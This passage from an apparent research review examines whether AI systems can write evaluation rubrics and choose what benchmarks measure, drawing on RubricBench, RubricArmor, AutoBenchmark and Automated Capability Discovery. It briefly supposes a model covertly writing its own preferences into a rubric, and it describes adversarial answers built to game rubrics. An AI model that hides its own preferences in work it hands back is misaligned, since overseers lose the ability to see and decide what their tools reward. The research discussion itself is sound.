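F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α₆w₆z₆,

where zᵢ is positive if criterion i favours answer A and negative if it favours answer B, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the request. The system prefers A if F is positive. It learned the values of w and α from more than 30,000 pairs in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

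On RubricBench, this method was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the same judge used human rubrics. HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources, but Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples before training.

Weighting the criteria mattered even more than finding them by comparing answers. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the usual question replaced the comparison, and to 64.3% when the six learned criteria were weighted equally. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, concludes that models are limited by their ability to rank criteria, not to generate them.

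This suggests that a model often lacks information about what people want, which the request alone doesn't supply. A person who had never worked at the company would face the same limit if they had to guess which review comments its programmers found useful.

### Expert rubrics

Examples of human rubrics can supply the missing information too. For *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They report results for only one rubric-writing model, Qwen3-14B, which is small by current standards. Smaller Qwen3 models often produced incorrectly formatted rubrics.

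One conversation was with a woman in labour at a rural health post that couldn't perform surgery. The doctors' rubric gave 7 points for telling her that if the umbilical cord came out first, she should raise her hips and not push it back. It took away 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's rubric covered the need for an urgent transfer and the warning signs, but most of its criteria would have applied to almost any emergency.

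The model also gave some criteria the wrong sign. One gave −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management", so a judge that followed the rubric literally would have penalised the cautious behaviour the criterion was meant to reward.

When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model doctors' rubrics for 20 similar conversations, it wrote more specific criteria. The rank correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the doctors' rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. The rating for how closely its criteria matched the doctors' rose only from 0.521 to 0.567 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new rubrics were more repetitive.

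The doctors' rubric wasn't perfect either. It gave 7 points for saying that light pressure might help in a long labour, but took away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

### Whether one model's rubric works for another

A company might want one model to write a rubric and a cheaper one to apply it. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied this in *Learning to Judge*. In a project called GER-Eval, they had models write their own criteria for judging text and then apply them.

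*Learning to Judge* reports that models produced sensible criteria and applied their own fairly consistently, but their scores became less reliable when the task required factual knowledge. Different models agreed with each other less than each model agreed with itself. GPT-4o's results carried over to other models better than results from Meta's Llama models did.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that agreement among five models was 0.7 to 0.8 for rubrics about dialogue but below 0.2 for rubrics about summaries of biomedical papers, on a measure where 1 means the scores match perfectly. The models may apply different standards for a good summary, or they may lack the biology knowledge needed to apply the criteria. High agreement doesn't prove quality, since all five models could overrate long answers.

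### What the gap measures

RubricBench counts a judgement as correct when it matches the human preference, so a model with a different but coherent idea of a good answer would do badly. The gap shows that models often fail to work out human standards from a request, but it does not show that they are unable to form other standards. GER-Eval suggests that they can, because a model that applies its own criteria consistently has a standard of some kind, whether or not it is good.

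However, some of the models' rubrics are mistaken by almost any standard, not just unusual. The model's rubric preferred the converter that was presented as handling every query but failed on some. The ivermectin rubric treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the drug never works. RubricBench's overall figures don't measure how much of the gap comes from such mistakes and how much from legitimate differences in preference.

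The results from Sun and colleagues also suggest that human rubrics aren't the only good ones. Their learned criteria and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one case, a user wanted a short email reply. The human rubric favoured an answer with more information, while the learned criteria favoured the one that kept to the request, which people also preferred.

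Even so, a developer who commissions a rubric usually wants it to reflect human standards. The company wants to know which AI reviewer will help its programmers. If the programmers ignore long comments, a rubric that rewards thoroughness will lead the company to choose the wrong reviewer, however good the arguments for thoroughness are. The stakes are higher in training because the model learns to do whatever the rubric rewards. And when an answer could hurt someone, the people at risk have a strong claim to decide what counts as acceptable.

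Human standards can be wrong, and a comparison with a human reference penalises criteria that improve on it. A model can still suggest a better criterion openly, as a human consultant would, and let the company decide whether to adopt it. If the model put its own preference into the rubric without saying so, it would take that decision away from the company, which might never notice.

### Criteria that change during grading

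People often don't know exactly what they want until they see some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched developers write criteria for judging a model's outputs. The developers kept changing their criteria as they graded, because reading the outputs helped them work out what mattered. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers adding common errors to their marking schemes while grading assignments.

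*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that both people and a language model refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs. It also raises the concern that they were only reacting to quirks of those outputs. For example, if the first 20 reviews a developer reads all contain spelling mistakes, she might add a criterion about spelling that has little to do with the quality of the next thousand.

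A useful revision should therefore improve judgements of answers that the author hasn't seen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested this with RubricArmor, a system that looks for answers its own rubric would wrongly reward. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a rubric for a request.
2. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
3. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and makes the answer much worse.
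4. A repair agent changes the rubric so that it detects the fault.
5. The system keeps the change if the faulty answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. The attacker's answer, that Paris was the capital and was in Asia, earned full marks until the system added a criterion to catch the error.

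Yang and colleagues then used the finished rubrics to choose between pairs of answers that had not been used to write them. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, average accuracy over nine sets of pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%. The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

Seeing a faulty answer was essential. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate faults. This may explain why simply asking models to refine their rubrics didn't help in RubricBench. It also fits what Shankar and colleagues saw in people, although RubricBench's experts wrote good criteria without seeing any answers.

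RubricArmor also improved rubrics written by other models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1. The gains were sometimes small. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GLM-5.1 rose from 85.4% to 86.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1's first rubrics were already good, perhaps because a capable model can solve such problems and write the correct answer into the rubric.

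AI systems can revise their criteria in response to answers, and the revisions can help. Sun and colleagues' method does this by adding criteria for pairs that it had misjudged. The co-evolved paper reviewer in the Red Queen system similarly became stricter about AI-written papers.

In RubricArmor, though, the model that confirms faults applies the same idea of quality throughout, and the rubric moves closer to that idea. A developer who reads a hundred reviews might instead stop caring how many bugs they mention, because the most useful ones taught her programmers something. None of these experiments tested whether a model could change its idea of quality in this way for a good reason.

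## Whether AI systems can decide what is worth measuring

Rubrics are written in response to somebody's request, and most systems that write benchmarks start with a construct that a person has chosen. In Meta's AutoBenchmark project, Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave, and in one run the AI agent had to decide for itself what to measure. They published the results on 30 October 2026 and concluded that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in forming the idea.

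### How AutoBenchmark works

In every run, the agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to build ten tasks for testing AI agents that do research. It first wrote down what the tasks should measure and compared at least three ways of measuring it. It then gathered sources and built the tasks, each with instructions, files for the solver, a scoring rule and a reference solution. If the reference solutions scored below 90% under the agent's own scoring rules, the system sent the tasks back for repair.

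Muse Spark 1.1 itself and Muse Glimmer, a weaker Meta model, then each attempted every task once. Because impossible tasks also produce low scores, five model judges reviewed the benchmark. The first judged whether it measured the stated ability, the second whether the tasks and answers were correct, and the third whether a better agent could solve the tasks with the material supplied. The fourth judged whether progress on the benchmark would be useful to science, and the fifth gave an overall verdict.

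In each of ten iterations, the agent read the solvers' answers and the judges' verdicts, then revised the hardest version of the benchmark that all five judges had accepted. It could have made the tasks harder by targeting the solvers' particular mistakes, so another judge checked whether an author who had never seen the solvers' answers would have made the same changes. Two models outside the loop also took the tests. Nvidia's Nemotron was tested after every iteration, and Claude Opus 5 was tested on the final selection.

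The four levels of human direction ranged from none to advice during the work. The second level was a one-sentence instruction that set only what to measure. The third was a detailed specification with selected sources, which also set much of the method.

### Harder benchmarks with more direction

People directed the agent towards three abilities to measure. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing ideas that research has shown to fail, such as treatments that later trials overturned. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if scientists' replies to a peer reviewer resolve the reviewer's criticisms. SilentTrain Bench tests whether a model can fix bugs that worsen an AI system's training without causing an error message.

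The table gives the scores of the two outside models on the selected versions. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark and human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
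| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues report that detailed direction halved the solvers' scores, while a one-sentence instruction lowered them only slightly. This fits the Rebuttal Bench results for Nemotron and for Muse Spark, which scored 90 on the undirected benchmark, 84.4 after the one-sentence instruction and 43.5 after detailed direction. It doesn't fit the results for Claude Opus 5. On Graveyard Bench, the one-sentence instruction lowered the score by 7.3 points compared with the undirected benchmark, and the detailed specification and sources together lowered it by only another 6.3.

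Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. If a solver's true average is 90%, its score on ten tasks has a standard error of up to 9.5 points, depending on how often it gets partial credit. Nemotron's drop of more than 40 points on Rebuttal Bench is much harder to explain by chance.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of human advice on an agent developing SilentTrain Bench. After five iterations with a detailed specification, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92, so they split the run in two. In one branch, the agent continued alone. In the other, a person told it to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files from the source projects instead of excerpts, and score repairs by testing how the program behaved. On the final versions, Muse Spark scored 88.1 without this advice and 64.2 with it, and Nemotron scored 83.8 and 48.8. The advice covered only how to measure the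 ability, not which ability to measure.

### What the model judges caught and what they may have missed

The judges found faults that the scores would not have shown. In one version, the solvers could read a note that a table left out two systems the reviewer had asked about, which gave away that the reply was inadequate. Another version contained bugs, such as failing to clear old calculations before the next training step, that were so well known that the solvers had probably memorised the fixes. In a third case, the agent cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was the home page of a school of public health.

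In the undirected run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions. The first version failed all five criteria, the third failed two, and the fourth was the first to pass. On Rebuttal Bench, the fifth version produced the lowest score so far, 47.4, but a judge decided that even a better agent couldn't solve its tasks fairly. The agent went back to the third version and eventually reached 43.5 with a version that every judge accepted.

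However, an example task from Graveyard Bench has a serious fault of its own. Li and colleagues say that the solver gets a neutral research goal and proposes ten hypotheses, without being told which idea has already failed. But the instructions in the example name that idea, which is to give farming households in rural Asia lockable boxes for their pesticides so that fewer people poison themselves. The solver also gets the trial that tested the idea and has to judge whether the trial refutes it. The first heading the solver has to fill in, "Refuted Tuple Extraction", reveals the expected answer.

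This task measures whether a model can read a trial report, not whether it avoids dead ends when coming up with ideas. If the judges accepted the version that contained it, they missed an obvious mismatch between the task and what it was meant to measure.

The answer key is debatable too. The trial recorded 293.3 poisonings a year per 100,000 people with the boxes and 318.0 without them. The adjusted rate ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.08. So the trial found no clear benefit, but its results are compatible with a reduction of up to 20%. Many statisticians would consider "inconclusive" a reasonable answer, but under the rubric, only "refuted" is correct.

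An example from Rebuttal Bench comes closer to replacing a standard. A reviewer of a study of mouse brains had asked for several kinds of evidence, including recordings of muscle activity. The scientists supplied weaker evidence on some points and admitted that they couldn't make the recordings, but the reviewer said the response was satisfactory. The solver has to disregard that judgment and compare what the reviewer requested with what the scientists provided. By that standard, two of the concerns are partly resolved and the third is unresolved.

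The stricter standard is reasonable, since reviewers sometimes give in out of politeness or fatigue. But this reviewer may have understood that the missing recordings didn't matter much. A solver that agrees with the reviewer loses marks, so some of the benchmark's difficulty may come from answers that specialists would dispute. The idea of overruling the reviewer may also have come from the human specification rather than from the agent.

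### Whether people are pivotal

The one-sentence instruction is the most informative condition for testing the claim that people are pivotal in forming the idea, because it supplies only the construct. If choosing the construct were the agent's main weakness, this instruction should have produced most of the improvement. It produced little or none for the Meta models and Nemotron on Rebuttal Bench, and the large gains came when people also supplied the method and the sources. The results for Claude Opus 5 point the other way, since the instruction alone produced about half of the improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people are good at turning an idea into hard tasks than that they are needed to have the idea.

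Even the value of detailed instructions is uncertain, because they always came with selected sources. In SPADE, where a model wrote its own games, removing the documents made the games far less varied. Sources may also explain much of AutoBenchmark's results. Li and colleagues could have tested this by giving one agent only the sources and another only the specification.

The comparison also rests on a single undirected run. Another run might have chosen a more difficult construct or a worse one. The agent was not entirely free either, since it had to build a test for research agents. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and served as all five judges, so a blind spot in the model could affect every stage. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, and Meta already had newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, when they published.

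A deeper problem is that the loop uses difficulty to choose between acceptable benchmarks. The judge of usefulness can reject a benchmark but can't rank the ones it accepts by how worthwhile they are. For example, a company choosing an AI code reviewer might want to know whether any of the candidates ever copies customers' passwords into its comments. If every candidate passed, the company would have learned something important, but the test would count as easy. AutoBenchmark would choose a harder test over it, even if the harder test measured something less important.

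Li and colleagues write that deciding which problems are meaningful is a judgement "we do not yet know how to delegate". That may be correct, but nobody in their experiment compared the worth of the agent's construct with that of the human ones. Researchers could make this comparison by collecting proposals from people and from several undirected agent runs, removing the authors' names, and asking specialists which tests they would pay to have.

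### The case for deciding together

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that people and AI systems should decide jointly what is worth measuring. It calls this approach co-improvement and contrasts it with self-improvement, in which an AI system does its own research without human involvement. In co-improvement, people and models together identify a problem, work out what a good test of it would require, build the benchmark and analyse the results. Weston also co-wrote the AutoBenchmark paper, which presents its results as support for this position.

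Weston and Foerster think that co-improvement would be safer, and also faster because people and models are currently good at different things. The argument about speed is temporary, since they expect AI eventually to surpass people by a large margin at every task. AutoBenchmark supports that argument for one model in 2026, at least if harder benchmarks count as progress.

The argument from safety holds even if people are no better at the work than AI systems. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, and people who take part at each step have more chances to notice and correct it. Weston and Foerster also want people always to remain part of important decisions, and no benchmark score could prove them wrong about that. A company's programmers may have a right to help decide what their AI reviewer is for, even if a model would choose a more informative test. But taking part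 may not protect them much if they only approve proposals they don't have time to understand.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also describes choosing goals as an advantage humans still have. In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

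Anthropic doesn't assume that this advantage will last. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the human choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, these results don't mean that the models have better judgement overall. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier to assess than choosing what to investigate, because the outcome of the session shows which steps helped.

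### Models that choose what to explore

Another line of research has let models choose their own tasks for years. In *OMNI* (2023), a language model decided which tasks an artificial agent should learn next. A world can contain endless tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Earlier attempts to define interest with a formula had gone wrong because systems found dull tasks that scored well on it. *OMNI* therefore used a language model to judge what was interesting, on the grounds that the model had absorbed human ideas of interest from human writing.

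*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this to tasks that nobody had defined in advance. A model proposed a task for a simulated robot and wrote code for the environment and the reward. It could put a ball and a moving target in a room and reward the robot for hitting the target, or keep the same room and penalise the robot whenever the ball touched the target. The system then compared the proposal with similar tasks in an archive and discarded it if it wasn't interesting enough. Otherwise, the robot trained on the task, and its success or failure influenced later proposals.

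*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) applies the same approach to evaluation. One model, the "scientist", invents families of tasks for another model, the "subject", which can be a copy of itself. For each family, the scientist names the ability being measured, writes several tasks, and either supplies a scoring program or has a model judge the answers. It then compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and keeps the new family only if it is "interestingly new".

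With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 accepted tasks at about ten cents each. They ranged from Sudoku to legal interpretation. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but not the third. Nobody had told the scientist to test any of these abilities, so in a narrow sense it chose hundreds of constructs without help.

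Human reviewers found 92.2% of the sampled tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic judge about GPT-4o's answers, though less often on very difficult tasks, and its verdicts were slightly too lenient. Such grading can be hard. Lu and colleagues present one answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but in it GPT-4o called an object a square pyramid even though the side view included a rectangular section below the triangle, which a plain pyramid wouldn't have.

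The reviewers judged whether each task made sense and measured what it was supposed to, but not whether the ability was worth measuring. The system gets no evidence about this either. It can learn that a task is too easy or too similar to an old one, but it has no way to learn later that a valid, new and difficult task was a waste of time. Lu and colleagues recommend using their system alongside existing tests, not in place of them.

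### Whose idea of interest

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC say that their systems borrow human ideas of what is interesting. Turing's reply to Lovelace applies here, because people also get their sense of what is interesting from teachers and books. A model can still produce something new when it applies borrowed taste to a situation that no human author had considered.

The choice of tasks also varies between models. Repeated runs with GPT-4o in both roles ended with similar collections of tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 accepted tasks, many of them more abstract or unusual. For example, GPT-4o had to reason about quantum-inspired biology and invent a language for creatures that navigate by echoes. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the more creative personality that Anthropic gave Claude in training. If so, people at Anthropic indirectly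 influenced which tests were chosen.

*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares models' judgements of mathematics problems with people's. Among 12 models from five families, Mistral's matched human judgements of which problems were interesting better than the other families' did, but matched judgements of difficulty less well. A model that predicts well which problems people find hard may therefore be worse at predicting which ones they find interesting.

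Models had more freedom in *Introducing BenchBench*, an informal experiment on the blog Strange Loop Canon (unrelated to the BenchBench of Zheng and colleagues). Each model read a report on existing benchmarks and had to invent a solvable one that leading models would fail. They could study their failures and try again. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, with a test in which a model calculates how much an employer should reimburse for a set of travel receipts, some of them duplicated or void.

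The blog notes that all the models drifted towards what it calls "bureaucratic forensics", and connects this with AI companies' interest in office work. The report on existing benchmarks may also have pushed them that way. The instructions rewarded difficulty too, and a pile of confusing receipts is an easy way to make a problem hard while keeping a single correct answer.

What is worth measuring depends on what someone intends to do with the result, so an interesting test isn't necessarily a useful one. An invented language for echo-locating creatures is more interesting than a missing check in a payment program, but a company would get more from testing whether its AI reviewer catches the missing check. Neither OMNI-EPIC nor Automated Capability Discovery is designed for a particular user.

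### The theory inside a benchmark

A model that learns what to measure from human writing may also learn human mistakes about measurement. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it measures, because its designer has to decide what counts as evidence of that ability. A designer who tests code reviewers on old bugs, for example, assumes that a good review is one that finds defects. Even a well-built test of this kind can't show whether a reviewer teaches junior programmers anything.

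The trap develops in stages. People treat a high score as proof of the ability, so developers work to raise the score. Systems that do well on the test then come to define the ability for everyone. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Goodhart's law assumes that the real target stays the same, but in the trap the target changes too. For example, "a good code reviewer" comes to mean only one that finds bugs, and people forget that they once wanted other qualities as well.

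Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit. The auditor states the ability a test is claimed to measure, identifies the theories behind that ability, works out what a system would need in order to have it, and checks whether the test can distinguish such a system from one that succeeds by other means. He applies the audit to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own from experience. They suggest counting how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new task, and how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might match the human figures without adjusting to feedback as it goes. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether the learning changed.

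This is a sensible experiment for a claim about how a machine learns. But Kalaitzidis's standard is very strict as a general rule, since a benchmark fails if a system without the right mechanism can pass it. A company doesn't usually care how an AI reviewer finds bugs, as long as it keeps finding them in new code. Kalaitzidis limits the audit to claims about mechanisms, and he says people should reject it if its criteria are no better than ordinary ones at telling systems apart. He gives a worked example on paper, but no experiment that could settle whether they are better.

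*Theory Trace Card* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of social abilities but proposes a milder remedy. Designers would attach a card to each benchmark stating how they define the ability, which parts of it the tasks exercise and what conclusions the scores can support. People could then use the benchmark without agreeing on a single theory. AutoBenchmark's agent already has to write a similar description, including a list of threats to validity. But a good description doesn't guarantee that the tasks will match it, as the pesticide example shows.

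People designed the benchmarks that Kalaitzidis criticises, so his argument doesn't show that machines would choose worse constructs. It does suggest that using one model as author, solver and judge is risky, because all three are likely to rely on the same theory. The pesticide task is built on the theory that a trial without a clear benefit refutes an idea. A judge that relied on this theory would not flag the answer key. A second model from another company might flag it, and a specialist in public health probably would.

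### Whether anyone has adopted a machine's choice

Kelly made acceptance by a community a condition of creativity. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of researchers adopting a benchmark for which an AI system chose what to measure without human direction. Such a case may exist inside a company or in a little-noticed paper, but no such benchmark has become a standard test as SWE-bench did.

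The nearest case in practical use comes from Meta. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from changes a company's programmers have already made. The agent runs models of known relative strength on each draft, works out why a draft fails to rank them correctly, and repairs it. People check its work at certain points. The team used the agent to build benchmarks for five groups of developers at Meta. On settings the agent hadn't used during construction, the benchmarks correctly ranked Claude Opus 4.7 higher when it put more effort into its answers.

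In this system the agent decides which code changes to use and how to present them, but people had already decided that the benchmark should measure how well models work on their own code. The developers have accepted the agent's work on the items, which is a smaller step than accepting its judgment about what is worth measuring. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that a benchmark can pass all the automatic checks and still be invalid.

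Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work together on computers, had a little more freedom in 2025. The organisers asked them to design a benchmark of how well models pursue open-ended goals and then to take it. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, a summary that a Claude model wrote, three agents independently produced almost identical plans with the same name. The agents spent about two weeks writing documents before a person told them to start testing. They eventually attempted about 95 tasks, but left the results scattered across files that other people couldn't open.

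Nobody could have adopted that benchmark, whatever its merits, and the agents were much weaker than current ones. Automated Capability Discovery did better on adoption. It published its code and tested a second model, Llama 3 8B, on the tasks that GPT-4o had invented for itself. This shows that a machine's tests can be reused, although in this case the system's own developers reused them.

The lack of adoption is weak evidence about what AI systems can do. AutoBenchmark's undirected run became public only five weeks ago, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the resulting benchmark, so researchers would have had little reason to use it even if the construct was good. Most human-designed benchmarks don't become standards either. A stronger test would be to publish a machine-chosen construct in a usable form, with tasks that are hard for current models and an argument for why the construct matters.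 If researchers still ignored it after a year or two while adopting similar work by people, the next question would be whether they had found a fault in it or had simply not wanted a machine to choose.
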